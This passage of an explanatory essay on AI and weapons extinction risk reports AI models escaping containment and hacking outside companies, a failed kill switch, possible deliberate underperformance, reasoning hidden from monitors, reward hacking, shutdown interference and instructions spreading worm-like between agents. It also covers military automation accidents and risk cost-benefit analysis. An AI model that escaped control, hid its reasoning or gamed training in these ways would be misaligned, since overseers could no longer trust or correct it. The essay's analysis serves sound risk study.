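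Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, drew much the same conclusion about Astra. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Apollo as saying that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Astra could also solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, and had some control over what it wrote, so its written reasoning was less useful to monitors. OpenAI conceded that it would probably not catch the model deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

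Artificial tests can therefore err in either direction. They may provoke behaviour that would never occur in ordinary use, or hide behaviour that would.

Monitoring real work avoids part of this problem. In an assessment of Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. These actions were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at a separate goal, and the monitoring found no long-running deception. These results are more reassuring than a laboratory score, but a rate just below 0.01% would still mean almost 100 such actions in every million outputs, not counting any that the monitoring missed.

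### Accidents at AI companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's models were taking an internal test of hacking ability when they escaped from an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. 日本時事新聞 reports that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot".

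Transformer calls it a textbook case of misalignment, because the models attacked a real company in pursuit of the goal they had been set, and nobody had designed the test to see whether they would scheme. This partly answers the complaint that experiments are contrived. But OpenAI had deliberately disabled the models' safeguards against hacking and given them hacking problems to solve. The models were meant to hack, but not to hack a real company, and a model doing someone's accounts would have been much less likely to start an attack.

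OpenAI described its response in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It had also extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run in which models used tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

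Another escape followed on 20 September. An agent in training, working on a search task, found a gap in its restrictions and sent a question to a chatbot on the internet. The harm was trivial. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the escape within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, yet the run continued until two and a half hours had passed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

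The agent escaped even though its training already penalized such behaviour, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI abandoned that training run and planned a new one with more safeguards. The penalty had evidently not taught the agent to stay within its limits reliably. This is direct evidence against the hope that developers can simply train out each fault as they find it.

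OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's revised approach, which is to train models to behave as intended, confine them, block dangerous actions and monitor what they do. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and a central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That does not include the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do, which was part of the delay in September. The company says that, during research, it cannot yet rely on a model's good behaviour alone to prevent harm.

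These accidents support the fifth premise of the accident argument, that those in charge may fail to foresee or stop a dangerous process. The fourth premise, that disaster comes before people can learn by trial and error, was false in both cases. OpenAI found the faults and changed its methods, though it might not get that chance with a more capable system.

On 28 September OpenAI also announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. Customers want agents to be persistent, so the fault came from the same quality that made the model useful.

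Stopping the release is evidence that tests can catch a problem in time and that a company will sometimes accept the commercial cost. It is weaker evidence that the model was dangerous. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems in London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm, and warned that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of single agents do not predict. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher, welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of an advanced training run before continuing it. It said the company was still working towards a full safety case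 of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power.

Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its security tests and found three, or about one in 47,000, in which models had reached the open internet, which 北京商报 attributes to badly configured test networks. Two affected businesses had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a similar mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In these cases people made the first error, and the models then used the access it gave them.

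### What experts expect

Surveys of experts cover the whole argument, including the steps that nobody can test, but their results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one of the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They asked different groups slightly different questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

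| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that they cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the probability of it happening that way cannot be higher than the probability of AI causing it in any way. The researchers' median answer was nevertheless twice as high for loss of control as for the general question, presumably because the wording brought a particular story to mind. All three questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, so none of the figures is an estimate of the probability of extinction alone.

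Wording had an even larger effect elsewhere in the same survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When Grace and colleagues asked instead about every occupation becoming fully automatable, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Only about 15% of the people they contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to reply than others. The survey was conducted in late 2023, before most of the systems described above existed.

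The Forecasting Research Institute used a narrower definition in a 2022 tournament, counting extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median estimate among its AI experts was a 3% chance that AI would cause this by 2100. Among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, it was 0.38%. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, hardly narrowed the gap. Selection may explain some of the gap, since about 42% of the experts in the tournament had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

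Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. But the institute found no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and opinions about extinction, so track records do not settle which group to believe.

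The format in which people answer can affect their estimates more than any argument does. In related work with the public, the institute found a median of about 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 when people answered in percentages. When others saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in odds, the median was about 1 in 15 million, some 750,000 times lower. Most people evidently have no stable number in mind. Experts may do better, but the inconsistent answers in the researchers' survey suggest that they have this problem too.

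Some of the disagreement reflects unfamiliarity with the argument. In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, Severin Field found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least worried respondents tended to know the least about such ideas. Studying the argument may persuade people, or people who already find it persuasive may be more likely to study it.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, gave one of the strongest recent warnings at a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported Christiano as saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano attributed the risk to reward hacking, because training rewards high scores instead of real help and models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's knowledge of the training methods gives the warning weight, but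 a takeover would not necessarily cause extinction. In 2023 Christiano had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%. These figures imply that half of takeovers would leave most people alive, and some people could survive the others.

Another warning concerned misuse rather than accidents. Bill Gates said in September 2026 that misused AI tools could help cause a disaster that kills a billion people, according to 北京商报.

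Some researchers with comparable expertise are sceptical. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. He argues that language models understand the physical world poorly. This argument has weakened as models have improved, though it still applies to physical work. He also argues that engineers will build safe goals into the systems that replace language models, but this is a prediction about methods that do not yet exist.

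In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to putting numbers on the risk of extinction from AI. They pointed out that an insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from known laws. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither past cases nor a reliable theory, so their probabilities are personal judgments that look more precise than they are. This is a good reason not to treat 3% or 0.38% as a measurement, and an equally good reason to doubt confident claims that the risk is negligible.

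### Steps without direct evidence

Sienicki and Sienicki write that evidence for one step of the argument "does not automatically support the entire pathway". Nearly all the direct evidence about AI concerns the initial fault.

Nobody has observed an AI system pursuing its own goal for months across unrelated tasks. The models that hacked Hugging Face were trying to do well in a test, and the agent that reached a chatbot in September was working on a search problem. Nobody has seen a system keep itself running despite sustained efforts to stop it, either. Palisade's models interfered with a single shutdown command in an experiment, which is much easier than continuing to run when engineers can disconnect the computers.

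Some laboratory evidence of a self-sustaining process comes from OpenAI, which in September 2026 described harmful instructions that spread between AI agents somewhat like a computer worm, because each affected agent repeated them in its output. 北京商报 reports that this happened only in simulations and that OpenAI had seen no effects outside them. It also mentions a claim by the American politician Andrew Yang, citing an unnamed laboratory head, that the agents in the July escape might have left instructions for copying themselves around the internet. OpenAI has not confirmed this claim, which is very weak evidence because it is a second-hand opinion from an anonymous source.

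The remaining steps have not happened even on a small scale. No AI system has taken control of a country or a major industry against people's wishes. None has run the mines, factories and power stations it would need after human workers were gone, and none has killed a large part of humanity or pursued the last survivors.

The lack of evidence means different things at different steps. The absence of an extinction so far is only weak grounds for confidence about future systems, because of the observer selection effect. A system that had a lasting goal of its own, or strongly resisted being shut down, would probably leave signs in the records that companies now monitor. Finding none is mildly reassuring about current models. This reassurance will weaken if models get better at recognising tests and at working without visible reasoning, unless developers find other ways to see what the models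 are doing.

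## Robotic war machines

Posner also feared machines built for war, and his argument begins with chess. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5, a year after losing to him. Stone reports that Posner regarded chess as "modeled on war" and inferred that robots might one day beat any nation in a real war.

Posner admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because chess has a limited number of possible moves and its players cannot run out of supplies. Stone added that chess players see the whole board, whereas commanders have to guess what the enemy has and where it is. Poker is more like war in this respect, and in 2003 the writer James McManus judged that poker programs such as Loki, from the University of Alberta, were still a long way from challenging an expert. Stone suggested that machines might have just as far to go in war.

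### What games show about war

Machines took 12 more years to beat professionals at no-limit poker. In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands against four leading specialists in the two-player game and finished about $1.8 million ahead in chips. It had learned by playing against itself, and each night it repaired weaknesses its opponents had probed during the day. DeepStack, from Loki's university, beat professionals at about the same time. In 2019 a successor to Libratus won at six-player tables after training on less than $150 worth of computing. Hidden information is not the barrier Stone thought it might be. In 2022 a program from Meta ranked among the top tenth of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, so negotiation is not a barrier either.

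These programs practised under fixed rules, and a computer could score every attempt, as it can with mathematical proofs. Nobody can write down the rules of a war, and an enemy can do things that never came up in practice. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes engineers who spent six days teaching a robotic sentry to detect approaching marines. On the seventh day eight marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and the sentry detected none of the eight. Newer systems would be harder to fool this way, but soldiers would look for new tricks.

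Simulations can also leave out the hard part of a task. In 2020 an AI pilot won all five of its simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot, but the simulator gave it its opponent's exact position. War also requires fuel, repairs and factories, and winning battles does not always decide the outcome, as the United States found in Afghanistan.

The games are good evidence that machines can outdo people at narrow military tasks that engineers can simulate well, but weak evidence that robots could defeat a whole nation. Even if robots could, a victory their owners wanted would not be an accident.

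### Autonomous weapons in use

Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves once activated, have existed for decades. The Phalanx gun, which has protected American warships since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, because a sailor would often be too slow. The Israeli Harpy drone circles over an area and dives into any enemy radar it detects. Most drones in the war in Ukraine are not autonomous in this sense, because a person steers them to the target. Some can complete the last stretch alone after a person has picked the target, which helps when the enemy jams the radio link.

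Such weapons could cause an accident by attacking the wrong target, by escalating a conflict faster than people can intervene, or by no longer responding to their owners' commands. The evidence is much better for mistaken attacks than for the other two.

### Attacks on the wrong target

The Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and other missiles. In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, and killed both crew. Several faults combined:

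- The software classified the jet as a missile aimed at radars, because its criteria for such missiles were too broad.
- The jet's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had apparently failed.
- The battery had no working link to other units that might have corrected the mistake.
- The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to trust the system.

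On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to later accounts, an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. Between the two accidents, an American F-16 detected a Patriot radar locking on to it, and its pilot attacked the radar. No one was hurt in that attack.

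People approved the shot at the Tornado, so it was not a fully autonomous attack. The second shot was much closer to one. The Tornado case shows that human approval adds little safety if the person has no independent information and no time to look for any.

The allies flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have reported about ten false missiles, more than the real ones. Even a low error rate can produce mostly false targets when real ones are rare.

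A deadlier accident is weaker evidence about autonomy. In October 2007, a computerised 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung round during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa and fired along a line of neighbouring guns, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. The official investigation blamed a mechanical failure, although early reports had blamed the software and some headlines had called the weapon a robot cannon. The gun was reportedly in manual mode, and it had not selected a target. The accident shows how quickly a powerful automatic gun can kill people when it comes loose, whether or not it has a computer.

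### Escalation faster than people can intervene

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to report to his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, reasoning that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as rocket flames.

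It is unclear how close this came to war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the report. But a machine programmed to retaliate whenever the satellites reported an attack would have started a nuclear war.

The same problem of rare events applies here. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, that the system always detects one, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Then

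P(real attack, given an alarm) ≈ 0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

An automatic response would be wrong about 99 times in 100. Even if AI cut the false alarms tenfold, the response would still be wrong about ten times in 11. Better sensors would help, but they would not make it safe to remove the person.

Some strategists nevertheless argue that automating nuclear retaliation gives an enemy less reason to attack in the hope that a frightened leader will not respond. This argument is sound for deliberate attacks, but no one could stop a fully automatic system from retaliating by mistake. The defence website War on the Rocks describes Perimetr, a Soviet-era system for automated nuclear retaliation, which some media reports say now uses AI. By most accounts, Perimetr avoids part of this danger by leaving the final step to officers in a bunker.

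Petrov's alarm involved only one side's machines. When two automated systems respond to each other, the result can be extreme even if neither is faulty. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same biology textbook. One set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at 1.2706 times. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

The price rose by about 27% a round and passed $23 million before anyone noticed. Two armed systems would escalate in a similar way if each answered an attack with a slightly larger one.

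The stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was faster and more complicated. American regulators traced it to a program that was selling 75,000 contracts tied to share prices. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points, or 9%, mostly within minutes. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

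Scharre's earlier book, *Army of None* (2018), uses the term "flash war" for the military equivalent of a flash crash. The analogy is useful but limited. Trading programs share a market and can respond within thousandths of a second, whereas an army needs minutes or hours to move most of its weapons. Computer networks are an exception because both attack and defence can be automatic. A flash war would also be harder to stop or reverse. The exchange could stop every trader at once and cancel thousands of trades afterwards, but no authority can do that for two countries at war. There is no known case of opposing autonomous weapons escalating a conflict by themselves, though there have so far been few opportunities for this to happen.

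### War games with language models

Researchers have had language models play national leaders to test whether AI systems escalate conflicts. In an early experiment, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run an imaginary country. On each of 14 turns, the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested tended to escalate, even when the game began without a conflict. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which produced justifications such as "We have it! Let's use it."

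The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in the same year, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that they found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Lamparth's team also found considerable overall agreement between the two.

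Payne then ran a more elaborate experiment with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn:

1. Both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move.
2. Each announced what it intended to do.
3. Each secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.
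4. With a small probability, the program replaced the action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident. Only the side responsible knew that it was unintended.

The table gives the percentage of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
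| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column represent very few events. Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself as two, so 7% is one case and 14% is two. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Both of GPT-5.2's cases came from the accident rule, which turned a lesser choice into the maximum. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a large nuclear campaign and described it as "strictly limited to military targets".

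That case fits the subject better than the headline figures do. The accident was disastrous because the model had already climbed almost to the top of the escalation ladder. If it had only made a conventional skirmish somewhat larger, it would have mattered little. Deadlines also increased escalation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

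Twenty-one games are too few to give reliable rates. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the change. The setting also encouraged aggression, since one of the two countries had a risk-taking leader and every game produced a winner. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. A comparison with people playing the same game would be fairer, because real leaders know that real people will die. The models may also have treated the game as fiction.

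*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), published six months later, adds decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Games of this kind are a good reason not to rely on a language model's advice in a crisis, though they are not evidence that any government intends to let one launch missiles.

### A force that stops answering to its owners

The argument from resources and survival, which gives one reason a capable AI system might resist its owners, would also apply to a system that commanded weapons. No army has experienced such resistance. The best-known story of it, which Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told at a London conference in 2023, is false. He described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator when the operator refused permission for some attacks. Hamilton later explained that this was a thought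 experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

Operators have lost control of weapons in simpler ways. In 2009 American operators lost contact with a Reaper drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and an American fighter shot it down before it could leave the country. In 2010 a US Navy robot helicopter lost its link during a test and strayed towards the restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control. Each incident involved a single aircraft that was not pursuing a goal of its own.

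A large robotic force could fail more seriously because its machines might all run the same software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers around the world within hours. Those computers merely stopped working, but a faulty update to a fleet of armed drones could change what they treat as a target. Human soldiers also make mistakes, but they seldom all make the same one at once, and some refuse orders that seem insane.

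Military needs also make drones harder to switch off. Enemies jam radio signals, so armies want drones that keep fighting after they lose contact, but a drone that can fight without a signal may not receive an order to stop. Designers can reduce this danger with timers and geographical limits that work without a radio link. Most small drones are also limited by their batteries, which last less than an hour. If an enemy broke into the drones' software and turned them on their owners, that would be misuse rather than an accident, though the same weaknesses would have made it possible.

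### From a battlefield accident to extinction

In every case above, the harm stopped quickly. The Patriots fired a few missiles, the South African gun fired one burst, and a lost drone eventually runs out of fuel. The second premise of the accident argument fails because weapons do not make more weapons. A battlefield accident could threaten everyone only if it started a nuclear war, or if the machines existed in vast numbers and supplied themselves.

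Present production is far below what the second possibility requires. Ukraine could make about four million drones in 2025. At that rate, even if every drone killed one person, it would take about 2,000 years to kill the world's 8.2 billion people. Factories could expand enormously, but a robotic army, like a hostile AI system, would first need an industry that could run without human workers, and no such industry exists.

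Nuclear war is more plausible because about 12,000 nuclear weapons already exist. A robot could trigger such a war without firing one of them. If an autonomous ship or drone sank a rival's submarine by mistake, leaders might retaliate and then choose to escalate. Maas (2023) points out that military AI extends far beyond "killer robots" to logistics, communications and cyberwarfare, so the mistake might also start in a computer that controls no weapons.

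AI could also mislead the people who command nuclear forces. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, published by the Singapore institute RSIS, discusses this risk. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that developers have little data for training or testing a warning system, and one that does well in simulations may fail in a crisis. An enemy might secretly corrupt the training data. Fast recommendations could leave less time for diplomacy, and operators under pressure might trust a machine because it seems objective. Because the systems are secret, nobody outside the nuclear states can check how serious these problems are.

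A nuclear war would probably not kill everyone directly, because the blasts and the worst fallout would miss much of the world. The larger danger is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues combined models of climate, crops and fisheries, and estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion. They assumed that international food trade would stop. Even so, in the model roughly a billion people were still alive two years after the larger war, and countries such as Australia could still feed themselves.

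Scientists dispute the amount of soot. A team at Los Alamos simulated a smaller war in 2018 and found that little soot would rise high enough to stay aloft. Researchers who study nuclear winter replied that the team had assumed too little fuel for the fires. In 2025 a committee of the National Academies reviewed the evidence and found large uncertainties at every stage, from the first fires to the effects on food.

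The uncertainty means extinction can't be ruled out, but known mechanisms would not easily cause it. Survivors would include people on distant islands and in the southern hemisphere, and some would have fish, livestock and stored food. Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND study of AI and extinction, has written that even setting off every existing nuclear warhead would probably not kill everyone. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.074% chance that they would cause extinction. The experts gave 8% and 0.55%. Both groups were guessing about an unprecedented event, but both thought a nuclear catastrophe was many times more likely than extinction.

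Robotic weapons could therefore plausibly help cause the deaths of billions of people. Extinction would require either a much worse nuclear winter than the models predict or some further disaster that kills the survivors.

### Could automation make war safer?

People make mistakes with weapons too. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In 1994 two American fighter pilots looked at two US Army helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. A machine that read the data correctly might have prevented both disasters.

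Automation has saved lives in at least one part of military flying. Since 2014, American F-16s have carried a system that takes over when the plane is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has fainted. The Air Force credits it with saving more than a dozen pilots. But telling a soldier from a farmer is a much harder task than avoiding the ground, and enemy soldiers may try to deceive the system.

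Humans have caused far more mistaken killings than autonomous weapons, but they have also fired far more shots, so death totals cannot show which is more prone to error. A fair test would give people and machines the same information in the same situations and compare their errors, including failures to shoot at real threats. No army has published such a comparison for combat.

Machines might also make fewer mistakes on average than human crews but pose a greater risk of disaster. Suppose that 1,000 human crews each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking a wrong target on a given day. Together they average one mistake a day. Suppose also that 1,000 machines share a program with a 1 in 10,000 daily chance of a fault that makes all of them attack wrong targets. Together they average only 0.1 mistakes a day, but all 1,000 mistakes would happen at once, which an enemy could take for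 the start of a war.

The case for automation is strongest where a person would react too slowly and a machine's error would do limited damage, as with a ship's defence against missiles. It is weakest for nuclear weapons, where one mistake could cause a catastrophe.

### Deployment and rules in late 2026

Armies are adopting these weapons faster than governments are agreeing on rules for them. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) noted that a UN expert group on autonomous weapons had met since 2017 without producing a binding agreement. In September 2026 the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms, agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous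 weapons*, 2026).

On 21 November, in Geneva, the same countries agreed to spend two years drawing up an international instrument to settle which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which need only regulation. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most countries favoured a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and any decision required consensus. Some governments objected even to the word "negotiate", so the text uses "elaborate". Campaigners called the result watered down. The agreement is the first formal step towards an instrument, though one reluctant country could block the outcome.

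Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans to unite the American military's scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters. A memo of 30 November calls for the new command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, more than a year before the Geneva talks are due to finish. Congress must authorize the command, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation does not pass. The command's stated mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons quickly. Many of these may be remote-controlled, so the command's name does not show how many will choose their own targets.

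Governments come closer to agreement on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle for the United States and China. A year later the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution demanding that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

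According to RSIS, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first. Their votes therefore do not mean that they want machines to decide. On 4 December 2026 the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons repeated the demand for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

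The pledges also do not define what counts as control. Giving a leader a few minutes to approve a launch based on an AI system's warning would satisfy the plain wording of most of them, although this is the kind of control the Patriot crew had when it shot down the Tornado.

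## Weighing a small or unknown chance of extinction

Someone has to decide whether to run a collider or train a more powerful AI system even when nobody knows how likely a disaster is. Economists usually begin with the expected cost, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people about once a century. That averages 2,500 deaths a year, and he compares the yearly cost of protection with this figure instead of the full death toll. Past tsunamis give a rough idea of how often to expect another, but there is no such record for human extinction, and people disagree about how to value the loss.

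### Posner's calculation for RHIC

In his book, Posner asked whether RHIC was worth its cost. He assumed that it would run for ten years and discounted future sums at 3% a year, which makes $1 a year for ten years worth about $8.53 today. Stone gives the other figures:

- The benefits were $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion in present value.
- The costs were $600 million to build the machine and $130 million a year to run it, or $1.7 billion in present value.

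This left a gain of $400 million. Posner then added the danger from strangelets, assuming for the sake of argument a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction each year:

loss from extinction = 6 billion people × 2 × $50,000 = $600 trillion

expected cost per year = $600 trillion ÷ 10 million = $60 million

He doubled the population as a crude allowance for future generations. The expected cost over ten years is about $500 million in present value, which turns the gain into a loss of $100 million.

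Stone reports that Posner concluded RHIC should close, at least temporarily. The figures support not building RHIC, but they do not support closing it, because Brookhaven had already built the machine and could not recover the $600 million by shutting it down. For an existing collider, the benefit of $250 million a year exceeded the running cost and the expected cost of extinction combined by $60 million.

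### How easily the answer changes

Small changes to the assumptions reverse even that conclusion. The table repeats the calculation for building RHIC with different figures.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Value of a life | Yearly benefit | Net result over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $250 million | Gain of $400 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $50,000 | $250 million | Loss of $100 million |
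| 1 in 10 million | $40,000 | $250 million | About zero |
| 1 in 10 million | $50,000 | $300 million | Gain of $300 million |
| 1 in 500 million | $50,000 | $250 million | Gain of $400 million |
| 1 in 500 million | $5 million | $250 million | Loss of $600 million |
| None | – | $200 million | About zero |

These inputs are all uncertain. Posner's 1 in 10 million falls between two published upper bounds, which are not estimates. According to Parson, Posner also came to think that the true benefit might be close to zero, while a supporter of the research might put it at $1 billion a year.

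The value assigned to a life makes the largest difference. Economists usually infer it from the extra pay people demand for dangerous work. If workers want $700 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the implied value is $7 million. Posner accepted figures of this size for ordinary risks in rich countries but cut them to $50,000 for very unlikely catastrophes. He reasoned that most of the world is poorer, and that people demand almost nothing to accept a tiny risk.

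Parson finds Posner's reduction in the value of a life for small risks unjustified. At $5 million a life, a person would pay only 50 cents to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of death, and Posner's figure lowers this to half a cent. Posner pointed out that no study of risky choices covers such small chances, but this is not evidence that people value their lives less when facing them. People often ignore small risks, but they tend to exaggerate unfamiliar or dreaded ones. Posner also argued that because the value of a life changes when risks are very large, it might change when they are very small. In the standard theory, however, the value levels off once the risk falls below about 1 in 1,000.

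How much weight to give future generations is also uncertain. At a discount rate of 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years, so distant generations barely affect the calculation. Without discounting, they could outweigh everyone now alive by a factor of millions. Doubling the present population to account for them is a compromise that isn't based on any particular theory.

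Parson concludes that people can use the numbers to support either answer, and will mostly use them to justify decisions they have made on other grounds. He thinks the real choice is between restraint and the pursuit of knowledge. He is probably right about the politics, but the calculation is still useful because it gives physicists and critics a definite number to argue about. With Posner's other figures, building RHIC was worthwhile if the yearly risk was below about 1 in 12 million. But the Harvard physicist Gary Feldman told The Harvard Crimson that the strangelet risk was so close to zero that "risk-benefit analysis is not helpful".

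Posner thought the figures for RHIC-II, a planned upgrade, were too uncertain for an ordinary calculation. Stone describes Posner's alternative, the "tolerable-windows approach", which means finding a range of spending that is neither grossly inadequate nor grossly excessive. Posner concluded that Brookhaven should postpone the upgrade so that physicists could do more research.

The same method gives an even wider range of answers for AI. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Spread evenly over 78 years, these are about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,600 a year. The expected yearly costs below use today's population of 8.2 billion, doubled as Posner did.

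| Forecast | At $50,000 a life | At $2 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $40 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| AI experts | $320 billion | $13 trillion |

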